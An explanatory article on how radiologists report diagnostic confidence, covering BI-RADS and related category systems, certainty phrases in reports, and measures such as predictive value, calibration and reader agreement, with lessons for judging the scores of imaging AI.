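# What radiology's confidence-reporting practice teaches about AI uncertainty in clinical imaging

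## What does it mean to be confident about a scan?

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and mammography (X-ray examination of the breast). They often can't be certain what an image shows. A shadow on a lung can be a cancer or an old scar, and the doctor who asked for the scan has to decide what to do based on the radiologist's estimate. Radiologists have worked for decades on how to state such estimates and check them afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI) that analyses scans raises the same problem, because much of this software produces a number that looks like a statement of confidence but may not be one.

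### From scan to report

A scan begins with a request from a referring doctor, ideally with a question to answer, such as whether a breathless patient has a clot in the lungs. A technologist takes the images. A radiologist reads them alongside the patient's history and earlier scans, then writes a report. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, sets out the report's usual parts. The findings describe what is visible. The impression gives the radiologist's conclusion, which is a specific diagnosis where possible and otherwise a list of candidates (a differential diagnosis). The radiologist also recommends further tests if they would help. The College also asks radiologists to name anything that may have made the examination less accurate.

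The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the ideal report as one that either gives an opinion or explains why the scan was inconclusive and suggests other tests. The placement of doubt also matters because, as McCoubrie (2026) notes in *The rules of actionable reporting*, the conclusion is the only section busy clinicians are guaranteed to read. A caveat that appears only in the findings may never reach them.

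Doctors and researchers check a scan reading later against a reference standard, which is the evidence they agree to treat as the right answer. For a suspicious lump, it is usually a biopsy. Nobody biopsies women with normal mammograms, so screening programmes wait to see whether those women are later diagnosed with cancer. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, a study of Taiwan's programme, counted a negative mammogram as a miss if the woman had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months.

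Some reference standards are much weaker. In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (2024), a review of AI for broken bones, eight of the fifteen studies took the opinion of two or more experts as the truth. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental AI, notes that reporting guidelines allow the experts to judge the same image that the AI judged. It mentions one label that caught only 27% of the disease visible under the microscope. Software that reproduced that label perfectly would get a perfect score while missing nearly three-quarters of the cases.

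### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Given a reference standard, researchers can count a test's errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both measure how the test performs when disease status is known, but a doctor knows the test result and needs to know how likely the disease is. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not. Calculating these values from sensitivity and specificity also requires the prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people scanned.

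Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, give the example of a commercial AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, on scans ordered for other reasons. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 patients at two prevalence levels, with counts rounded to whole patients.

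| In 1,000 patients | Prevalence 3% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clot, and the AI flags it | 28 | 470 |
| Clot, and the AI misses it | 2 | 30 |
| No clot, but the AI flags one | 48 | 25 |
| No clot, and no flag | 922 | 475 |
| Positive predictive value | 28 of 76 (37%) | 470 of 495 (95%) |
| Negative predictive value | 922 of 924 (99.8%) | 475 of 505 (94%) |

The software is right about 95% of the patients in both columns, but at 3% prevalence nearly two in three flags are false alarms, because a small error rate applies to 970 people without a clot. This can mislead hospitals because, according to Klontzas and colleagues, the studies that companies submit for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, which keeps the required number of patients manageable.

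A flag multiplies the odds of a clot by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.94 / 0.05, or about 19. The flag is equally strong evidence in both hospitals, but the probability of a clot after a flag differs because the odds before it differ. Odds of 3 to 97 become 57 to 97, a probability of 37%, while even odds become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

Mammography records from across the United States, pooled by the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), have the same pattern. In BCSC's *Screening Mammography Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate 2007-2013*, about 6 in every 1,000 examinations involved a cancer, sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity was 88.9%. The raw counts imply that only 4% of positive screens were cancers. For women who came in with a palpable lump, BCSC's *diagnostic mammography sensitivity specificity* gives fairly similar accuracy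 (sensitivity 92.3%, specificity 86.8%), but 7% of those examinations involved a cancer, and the positive predictive value works out at 34%.

Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015*, the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. In the BCSC figures, for example, the sensitivity of mammography was 60.8% among women who returned for a short-interval follow-up. Klontzas and colleagues call both measures independent of prevalence, which is true of the formulas but does not mean the measured values are fixed.

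### Ranking, calibration and agreement

A flag is a crude summary of what is usually a score or, for a radiologist, a degree of suspicion. A score can be good in one respect and bad in another.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients with the disease above patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but women at very high risk would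 then seem to need only conservative surgery.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who puts the probability of pneumonia at 30% for each patient in a group. If the radiologist is well calibrated, 30% of the group have pneumonia.

A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated, which can change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models' AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. But at the traditional threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which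 overestimated risk, would select 206.

Calibration also transfers poorly between populations with different disease prevalence. Suppose a clot detector's scores are well calibrated on a test set where half the patients have a clot. A score of 95% there means the evidence multiplies the odds of a clot by 19, as the flag in the table does. In a hospital with 3% prevalence, the same evidence should produce a score of 37%, even if the clots look identical in both places.

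Agreement between readers is a separate measure that requires no reference standard. Raw percentages overstate it because readers sometimes agree by chance. If two radiologists each called a random 10% of scans abnormal, they would agree on 82% of scans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. Two radiologists who each called 10% of scans abnormal and agreed on 90% of scans would have a kappa of 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. McCoubrie cites a study of how urgently emergency findings needed communicating, in which raters disagreed on 19% of cases and had a kappa of 0.7. High agreement is reassuring, but two readers with the same training can miss the same findings.

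Of these properties, discrimination gets most of the attention. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* that most public test sets for radiology AI reward ranking but not calibration.

### Calibration measures, worked through

A small example with twenty invented patients shows how the common measures behave. An AI gives each patient one of three scores, and the reference standard later shows that five of them have the disease.

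| AI score | Patients | With the disease | Observed share | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.1 is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, so the AI overestimates risk in those two groups.

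The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by group size: (10/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.2) + (5/20 × 0.2) = 0.10. Real scores rarely repeat, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the mean score in each bin with the observed share.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's score and outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). It doesn't require grouping patients, and lower values are better. In the 0.1 group, the nine healthy patients contribute 0.01 each and the one with the disease contributes 0.81, for a total of 0.90. The total over all twenty patients is 3.30, so the Brier score is 3.30 / 20 = 0.165.

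Relabeling the scores, so that 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.6, reduces the calibration error to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.145. The AUC stays at 0.77 because the ranking of the patients hasn't changed. An AI that ignores the images and gives all twenty patients a score of 0.25 also has a calibration error of zero. But its AUC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.1875, which is worse than that of the original, badly calibrated AI. A low calibration error on its own is therefore a poor reason to trust an AI's scores.

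The Brier score penalizes the useless forecaster because it combines calibration with discrimination, which is why Van Calster and colleagues class such scores as measures of overall performance. But it can mislead when a disease is rare. In the BCSC's screening population, giving every woman a cancer probability of 0 would produce a Brier score of about 0.006, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0.

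Calibration is harder to judge from small samples. Even if the AI's 0.8 were exactly right, a group of five patients given that score would include three or fewer with the condition about a quarter of the time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

The term "expected calibration error" is used for two formulas. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* (2026), a study of breast cancer AI, calculates it from the probability of malignancy, as above. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) calculates it from the probability of whichever answer the AI rates most likely. In screening, that answer is nearly always "no cancer", so the second formula mostly measures confidence about healthy people and may reveal little about suspicious cases.

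### Three meanings of confidence

When radiologists or AI developers say "confidence," they may mean the probability of disease, how far that probability can be trusted for this patient, or whether someone should act. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes a lot of confusion about AI scores.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of cancer at 50% for two patients. One has a sharp scan of a mass whose appearance is typical of both benign and malignant disease. The other moved during the scan, so the images are blurred. The second patient's estimate is fragile because a repeat scan could easily move it to 5% or 95%. Calibration cannot distinguish these patients because it describes groups. Strong calibration would require the probability to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian.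 Radiologists handle the problem by writing down the limitations of the examination. An AI needs to provide some equivalent alongside its score, in the form of an uncertainty estimate for the individual case.

Readiness to act depends on consequences as well as evidence. In the ovarian tumour example, Van Calster and colleagues give 10% as an often-recommended threshold for choosing advanced rather than conservative surgery, because operating on a malignant tumour is taken to do nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. At a probability p, the expected benefit is 9p and the expected harm is 1 − p, and these are equal when p is 10%. A surgeon can therefore be quite ready to operate on a woman who probably does not have cancer. When the researchers' group consulted clinicians in several countries, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Two doctors could therefore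 agree about the scan, accept the same 20% estimate, and choose different operations.

Some radiology reporting systems deliberately link these meanings. In BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, numbered categories connect a level of suspicion to a next step.

### Kinds of imaging AI

Imaging AI comes in several forms, and they express confidence in different ways:

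- Worklist tools move scans with a suspected emergency, such as a brain haemorrhage, to the front of the radiologist's queue.
- Detection tools mark a suspicious spot, often with a box around it.
- Scoring tools give a number for a whole examination or a single lesion, typically from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.
- Report-drafting tools write text. Some start from the images, and others turn a radiologist's findings into an impression, a use that *Chatbots in Radiology* (2025) reviews.
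- Autonomous tools issue a result without a radiologist's reading, perhaps only for scans that look clearly normal.

The same model can serve several of these purposes. A worklist flag or a box often appears because a score has crossed a threshold, and the user may never see the score. Klontzas and colleagues note that hospitals cannot always adjust the threshold in products approved for sale in Europe. When they can't, the manufacturer has already chosen the balance between false alarms and missed clots.

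## How did radiology turn suspicion into numbered categories?

As mammography spread in the United States in the 1980s, image quality and reporting varied widely between practices. The American Medical Association complained that reports too often contained unintelligible descriptions and ambiguous recommendations, as Burnside, Sickles and colleagues (2009) recount in *The ACR BI-RADS Experience*. The American College of Radiology launched a mammography accreditation programme in 1987 and formed a committee on reporting in 1988. The committee published the first version of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, in 1993.

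The committee wanted mammography to be "decision oriented", so a radiologist had to end each report by choosing one category from a short list, each with a standard recommendation. Since 1999, federal rules have required every mammography report to include a final assessment in wording similar to that of BI-RADS. According to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a category 4 report must use the word "Suspicious" or an approved equivalent, but the radiologist can leave out the number.

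### From description to action

A BI-RADS report links a description of the finding to a final category, a range for the probability of cancer and a recommended action. The descriptions come from a lexicon, a fixed list of defined terms for features such as the shape and margin of a mass. The BI-RADS committee chose terms that had separated benign from malignant findings in reader studies, in which several readers interpret the same cases with known outcomes. In one study, six radiologists read 150 cases, and a checklist of predictive features helped general radiologists perform at the level of mammography specialists.

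The terms are supposed to lead to a category. Tiny round calcifications scattered through the breast are a benign sign, for example, so they shouldn't lead to a biopsy. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* (2013), the fifth edition of the system, gives these categories for mammography:

| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | None given | More imaging, or comparison with earlier scans |
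| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up, usually at 6 months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
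| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | None given | Surgery when appropriate |

Categories 1 and 2 carry the same risk and advice. The radiologist uses 2 when the report describes a harmless finding, such as a calcified benign lump, and 1 when it describes no findings.

Category 3 is based on studies that followed women with particular findings instead of sending them for biopsy. The College lists three findings supported by such studies: a smooth-edged solid mass without calcifications, a focal asymmetry, and a single group of punctate (very small, round) calcifications. It advises radiologists to complete the diagnostic work-up before assigning category 3. When radiologists assigned it directly from screening images, many women had follow-up for lesions that could have been called benign at once, and a few cancers were diagnosed late. A finding that is new or has grown doesn't qualify,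 even if it looks benign.

Recommending biopsy above the 2% limit also implies that diagnosing one cancer promptly is worth 49 unnecessary biopsies (0.98 / 0.02), by the same arithmetic as in the ovarian tumour example.

Category 5 began as a label surgeons wanted for classic cancers, so that women in areas without image-guided biopsy could go straight to an operation. That use has almost disappeared now that nearly everyone has a needle biopsy first. The College kept the category because it helps doctors interpret a needle biopsy that finds no cancer. If the lesion is category 5, they should assume that the result doesn't fit the images and repeat the biopsy, usually by surgery.

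The fourth edition, in 2003, introduced the subdivisions of category 4 as an option. It described 4B as "intermediate" suspicion and 4C as "moderate concern". By 2013, 4B was "moderate" and 4C was "high". Doctors who knew only the words could easily have misunderstood a report written under the other edition, which is one argument for printing the percentages.

### A category for "not yet"

Category 0 has no probability range because the radiologist has not finished the assessment. In screening, a radiologist often reads mammograms in a batch after the women have gone home. If something needs a closer look, the radiologist assigns category 0 and the woman is recalled for further tests. The report should specify which tests, such as magnified views or an ultrasound.

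Category 0 lets radiologists withhold an estimate and say what they would need to make one. Without it, they would have to choose "benign" or "suspicious" even when the images don't show enough to decide. The patient whose images were blurred because she moved is an extreme case of this problem.

The College has tried to stop radiologists from using category 0 to avoid a decision. A practice that assigns category 0 while waiting for earlier mammograms needs a completely reliable tracking system and must issue a final assessment within 30 days, even if the old images never arrive. The College accepts that some practices may therefore never use category 0 this way. It also tells radiologists not to use category 0 while a woman waits for an MRI. They should instead give a final category based on the mammogram and ultrasound, so that a usable report exists if the MRI never happens.

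### Do the ranges match the outcomes?

BI-RADS gives its risks as numbers, so researchers can check them against biopsy results. Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues (2006), in *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*, asked five breast radiologists to grade 94 lesions using mammograms and ultrasound images. The lesions had already been biopsied, and 30 were malignant.

Elezaby, Li and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *ACR BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions in Diagnostic Mammography*. They examined 1,309,950 mammograms done to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding, drawn from the National Mammography Database, which collects records from practices across the United States. Two studies tested the same subdivisions on MRI, *Utility of BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions for Screening Breast MRI* (Strigel, Burnside and colleagues, 2017) and *Are we ready to stratify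 BI-RADS 4 lesions* (de Almeida, Bitencourt and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the share of graded lesions or examinations that proved to be cancer.

| Study | Images | 4A | 4B | 4C | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated range | | Above 2%, up to 10% | Above 10%, up to 50% | Above 50%, below 95% | 95% or more |
| Lazarus and colleagues | Mammography and ultrasound | 6% of 102 | 15% of 110 | 53% of 91 | 91% of 78 |
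| Elezaby and colleagues | Mammography | 7.6% of 16,784 | 22% of 10,408 | 69.3% of 4,099 | – |
| Strigel and colleagues | Screening MRI | 2.5% of 40 | 27.6% of 29 | 83.3% of 6 | 100% of 2 |
| de Almeida and colleagues | MRI | 14.2% of 169 | 41.2% of 136 | 77.2% of 114 | – |

In every study the cancer rate rises from each category to the next, and nearly all the rates are within the stated ranges. *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women*, a study of 173 women at one hospital, found a similar pattern, with rates of 7.5%, 40% and 85%. For category 3, *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* cites a study of women recalled from screening that found a two-year cancer rate of 1.86%, just under the limit.

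Two results in the table are out of range. The 91% for category 5 is weak evidence of a problem. Seven of the 78 gradings were of benign lesions, when about four would have been acceptable, but five readers graded the same lesions, so one or two misleading lesions could explain the difference.

The 14.2% for 4A on MRI is harder to dismiss, although its 95% confidence interval (9.3% to 20.4%) just reaches into the permitted range. About 40% of all category 4 lesions in that study were cancers, compared with about 20% in the study by Strigel and colleagues. As with the clot detector, a higher prevalence tends to raise the rate in every category unless the radiologists adjust. Strigel and colleagues had worried about this because women who have screening MRI are at unusually high risk. The rates in their study stayed in range, but only six examinations were graded 4C, so the confidence interval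 for that category is wide (36.5% to 99.1%).

The ranges are also wide enough to make the test easy to pass. In one study 15% of 4B lesions were cancer, and in another 41% were, yet both rates fall within the 4B range. BI-RADS categories are therefore only roughly calibrated. A patient can learn from her category whether cancer is unlikely, quite possible or probable, but not much more.

Elezaby and colleagues found that radiologists had subdivided only 33.3% of 125,447 category 4 mammograms. Biopsy results were available for about three-quarters of the total. The published counts imply a cancer rate of 21% in the undivided group, almost the same as the 20.5% in the subdivided group. But the rates within the three subdivisions were 7.6%, 22% and 69.3%, and a woman whose mammogram is labeled only "suspicious" could belong in any of them.

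### Would another radiologist choose the same category?

The five radiologists in the study by Lazarus and colleagues often disagreed on the final category. Their kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.28, usually labelled "fair". In an ordinary kappa, a small disagreement, such as 4A versus 4B, counts as much as a large one, such as 4A versus 5. Even so, 0.28 is low for the part of the report that determines what happens next.

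Radiologists can disagree about individual lesions even when the average cancer rates are good, because the rates combine all five readers. If one radiologist calls a lesion 4A and another calls it 4C, both gradings go into the averages, which can still come out right. But the patient's stated risk depends on who read her images.

Some of the disagreements would have changed a patient's care. Assuming that every reader graded every lesion, the readers made 470 gradings, including 150 of cancers. They chose category 4 or 5 in 142 of those 150. In the other eight, they gave a cancer a lower category, for which biopsy is not the standard advice.

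Readers agreed more on most descriptions than on the final category. Kappa was 0.66 for the shape of a mass on ultrasound and 0.48 for both shape and margin on a mammogram, but only 0.18 for the density of a mass. Agreement seems to weaken at the step from description to category. The practice that Strigel and colleagues studied had no formal criteria for assigning lesions to 4A, 4B or 4C. Its radiologists relied on their own experience and on published cancer rates for particular features.

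In a 1994 editorial, a critic of BI-RADS wrote that "expertise is the heart of the problem, not terminology". Two of the system's developers replied that without standard terms, nobody could collect the data needed to improve expertise. Both sides had a point. Radiologists who share a vocabulary can still judge the same lesion differently, as the kappa of 0.28 shows, but researchers could measure that disagreement only because all five readers used the same categories. The study that reported this kappa was small and used an edition of BI-RADS that was new at the time. Burnside and colleagues cite evidence that training in BI-RADS reduces variability, but acknowledge that disagreement between readers remains a challenge.

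### What changed in 2025

The current version, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025), keeps the numbered categories and their thresholds but makes some minor changes. Category 0 now has two labels, one for women who need more imaging and one for women whose earlier images the radiologist needs to see. Federal rules had required this split for mammography since September 2024. The advice for category 6 is no longer limited to surgery, because other treatments that destroy a tumour are emerging.

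The new version also extends 4A, 4B and 4C to MRI. In their review of the changes in *BI-RADS v2025*, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) describe the cancer rates in MRI studies as consistent with the thresholds. That is a little generous, since the 4A rates they list go up to 14.2%. They also note that radiologists should assign category 4 or 5 without delay to a finding that is already suspicious, rather than category 0. In 2013 the College discouraged radiologists from giving those categories directly from a screening mammogram, partly because doing so complicated the later analysis of outcomes.

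Most of the other changes are to the lexicon, and many remove distinctions that radiologists struggled to make or didn't need:

- "Punctate" calcifications are now simply "round", because measuring particles of about half a millimetre is impractical.
- "Coarse" now covers calcifications that used to be "popcorn-like" or "dystrophic".
- A "microlobulated" margin, one with tiny scallops, is now "indistinct", except on ultrasound.
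- "Focus", a term for a tiny bright spot on MRI, is gone, because sharper scans usually allow a more specific description.
- "Nonmass lesion" is a new ultrasound term for an abnormal area without a definite shape or edge.

One revision lets radiologists call a single widened milk duct benign when the woman has no symptoms and the images show no other suspicious features. They generally used to grade it 4A, which meant a biopsy, but newer evidence suggests that the risk in these cases is low.

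The College also updated its table of cancer risk by the shape of calcifications and removed the table based on their distribution. Shape may predict cancer better, but readers in the study by Lazarus and colleagues agreed less about the description of calcifications (kappa 0.32) than about their distribution (0.50). Nobody yet knows whether the new lexicon will make radiologists more consistent, and Minichetti and colleagues say its effect on practice remains to be defined.

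### Liver, lung and prostate

Other specialties borrowed the format, but the same number can mean very different things in different organs. LI-RADS, the College's system for the liver, applies to patients at high risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Its categories, LR-1 to LR-5, are defined in words. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Percentages of Hepatocellular Carcinoma in LI-RADS Categories with CT and MRI*, pooled 49 studies with 11,562 lesions to estimate what percentage of lesions in each category were hepatocellular carcinoma. The last column below gives the range of these percentages across CT and two types of MRI.

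| Number | BI-RADS: stated probability of cancer | LI-RADS: definition | LI-RADS: observed share with hepatocellular carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essentially 0% | Definitely benign | 0% |
| 2 | Essentially 0% | Probably benign | 1% to 10% |
| 3 | Up to 2% | Intermediate probability | 31% to 48% |
| 4 | Above 2%, below 95% | Probably cancer | 64% to 77% |
| 5 | 95% or more | Definitely cancer | 95% to 96% |

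A doctor used to breast reports could badly misread an LR-3. "Probably benign" means at most a 2% chance of cancer in the breast but as much as 10% in the liver. The word "definitely", used for LR-5, is also an overstatement. *LI-RADS v2017 for liver nodules*, a guide for radiologists, defines LR-5 as "100% certainty", and the American College of Radiology's *What are LI-RADS diagnostic categories?* says all LR-5 lesions are hepatocellular carcinoma. The pooled studies found that 4% to 5% were not. This matters because doctors often treat LR-5 lesions without a biopsy, whereas a category 5 breast lesion nearly always gets one.

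The figures for the middle categories may be too high. Doctors tend to obtain tissue from the lesions that worry them most, so studies that require a firm diagnosis can have unrepresentative samples. A lesion's chance of being cancer may also depend on the patient's other lesions. *Is concurrent LR-5 associated with a higher rate of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2024) combined individual records from 29 studies and found that 88.6% of LR-4 lesions were cancer when the same liver also had an LR-5 lesion, compared with 69.5% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the study supports keeping the categories unchanged, but a gap of 19 percentage points is too large to treat as evidence of no effect.

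LI-RADS is stricter than BI-RADS about how a radiologist reaches a category. The American College of Radiology's *CT/MRI LI-RADS v2018 Core* contains a table that combines lesion size with features such as brightening soon after the injection of contrast dye. A lesion of 20 mm or more that brightens in this way is LR-4. With one additional major feature, such as growth beyond a set threshold, it becomes LR-5. A radiologist who is unsure whether a feature is present must count it as absent. That rule should make radiologists more consistent, but a doctor who receives an LR-4 report can't tell from the category whether the lesion clearly lacked the extra feature or the radiologist couldn't decide.

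The liver system also has a counterpart to category 0. In the American College of Radiology's *CT/MRI LI-RADS v2017 Core*, LR-NC is for lesions that radiologists can't categorize because images are missing or degraded. It is narrower than category 0, which radiologists also use when the images are technically fine but inconclusive.

Like BI-RADS, Lung-RADS, which is used in CT screening for lung cancer, gives numerical probabilities. Its 2019 version put the probability of cancer below 1% for categories 1 and 2, at 1% to 2% for category 3, 5% to 15% for 4A and above 15% for 4B. The standard advice for 4A was another scan after three months. A breast lesion with the same probability would go to biopsy, which is easier and safer in the breast than in the lung. PI-RADS, for prostate MRI, uses a five-point scale without percentages, from "very low" to "very high" likelihood of clinically significant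 cancer. It leaves the decision about biopsy to doctors who also know the patient's blood tests and history.

### One number for a risk and a decision

A serious objection to BI-RADS is that its categories mix the probability of disease with the readiness to act. Categories 4A to 5 cover risks from just above 2% to nearly 100% but lead to the same recommendation. Category 0 means more tests are needed, and category 6 means the diagnosis is already known, so the numbers don't form a simple scale of suspicion. When Strigel and colleagues had to rank the categories for women with several findings, they placed category 0 between 3 and 4A.

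The v2025 rules for MRI contain an even clearer case, in which the category depends partly on what the surgeon would do. A radiologist may include a second suspicious finding in category 6, although no biopsy has proved it to be cancer, if it is within 2 cm of the known tumour, adds no more than 2 cm to the total extent and would not change the treatment.

Combining risk estimates with recommendations in the same categories can also distort the estimates. Suppose a radiologist thinks a lesion has a 4% chance of being cancer but would prefer to check it again in six months. Category 4A matches that estimate but comes with a recommendation for biopsy, so the radiologist might choose category 3 to get the preferred follow-up, even though it understates the risk. Burnside and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists don't use the categories and recommendations uniformly, but that doesn't establish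 how often this is the reason.

The College replies that linking the assessment to an action improves medical practice. A family doctor who reads "8% chance of cancer" still has to decide whether 8% is enough for a biopsy, and doctors answer such questions very differently, as they did for ovarian tumours. BI-RADS sets the threshold once, using studies of what happened to women who were followed instead of biopsied. Linking the assessment to an action also addresses the original complaint about ambiguous recommendations, which a probability alone would not.

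Radiologists can also depart from the standard advice without changing the category. The College recommends saying that biopsy should be performed "in the absence of clinical contraindication", which allows a patient or her doctor to defer it. Some women with category 3 findings choose a biopsy. *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* describes the categories and recommendations as "decoupled" since the 2013 edition. The radiologist with the 4% lesion could therefore assign 4A and explain in the report why follow-up is reasonable.

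On balance, the link between category and recommendation seems worth keeping, as long as the risk estimate stays visible beside the recommendation. The subdivisions of category 4 keep it visible. Because 4A, 4B and 4C all lead to biopsy, a radiologist has no reason to shade the estimate to get a preferred action. That may also be why so many radiologists don't subdivide. The objection to the link is strongest at the 2% border, where the category decides whether a woman has a biopsy or waits six months. A category 3 alone doesn't show whether the radiologist thought the risk was 1% or thought it was higher and preferred to wait.

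## Do certainty words in reports mean the same to everyone?

Numbered systems such as BI-RADS cover only a few organs and diseases. In most other reports, radiologists express doubt with phrases such as "suspicious for", "may represent" or "cannot exclude", and each radiologist chooses which to use. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, found wording of this kind in 33.8% of 642,569 report conclusions from one teaching hospital. They left out breast imaging because it already had a standard vocabulary.

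Individual radiologists expressed uncertainty in 20% to 55% of their reports. Some parts of the body are harder to judge than others, and chest specialists expressed uncertainty more often (55%) than brain and spine specialists (34%). But rates also varied within specialties, and years of experience didn't explain the differences. A doctor who reads "likely pneumonia" therefore can't tell how much of the doubt comes from the scan and how much from the radiologist's writing habits.

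A radiologist's choice of phrase can affect whether a patient has follow-up imaging. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports*, cite research in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". Some of that gap is reasonable because the first phrase expresses more doubt, but it is a problem if two radiologists would use the two phrases for the same cyst.

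### Choosing a phrase and understanding one

*Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) describes a survey sent to 239 radiologists at a teaching hospital, 142 of whom replied. An expert panel defined six levels of certainty, and the researchers asked each radiologist which of 16 common phrases they preferred for each level.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share who chose it |
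|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | "Consistent with" | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | "Highly suggestive of" | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | "Most likely" | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | "May represent" | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | "Unlikely" | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | "Very unlikely" | 40.1% |

"May represent" was the only phrase that a majority of the radiologists assigned to the same certainty level. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.217 here, so the radiologists disagreed about 78% as much as expected by chance.

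This is probably less serious than it sounds, because alpha counts a disagreement when one radiologist writes "compatible with" and another writes "consistent with", even if both mean the same thing. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues asked radiologists at another teaching hospital what probability each of 26 terms conveyed, on a five-point scale from below 10% to above 90%. The 54 who replied were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.7 points for most terms. Ten terms, including "consistent with", "compatible with" and "highly suspicious", fell in the top group, above 90%, so radiologists can choose different phrases and still understand each other.

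Other doctors may not understand certainty words the way radiologists do. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016) asked both groups how likely metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) was, given each of ten phrases in an imaginary report. The groups broadly agreed about which phrases were strong and which were weak, but the radiologists assigned a higher likelihood to five of them: "diagnostic for", "represents", "suspicious for", "compatible with" and "consistent with". The statistical evidence for a difference was strongest for "consistent with". In ordinary English that phrase means only that the evidence doesn't contradict the diagnosis, which may be why other doctors take it to express less certainty.

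Patients increasingly read their own reports, and their interpretations differ from radiologists' in less predictable ways. Ridley (2016), in *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*, reported on a survey that asked 115 patients and 59 radiologists how likely disease was given each of ten similar phrases. The two groups' answers differed on eight of them. For "consistent with metastatic disease", the median patient chose a likelihood of 51% to 75%, while the median radiologist chose 76% to 99%. For "probably metastatic disease", the median patient chose 100%, above the radiologists' 76% to 99%. Radiologists therefore can't close the gap just by using stronger language throughout.

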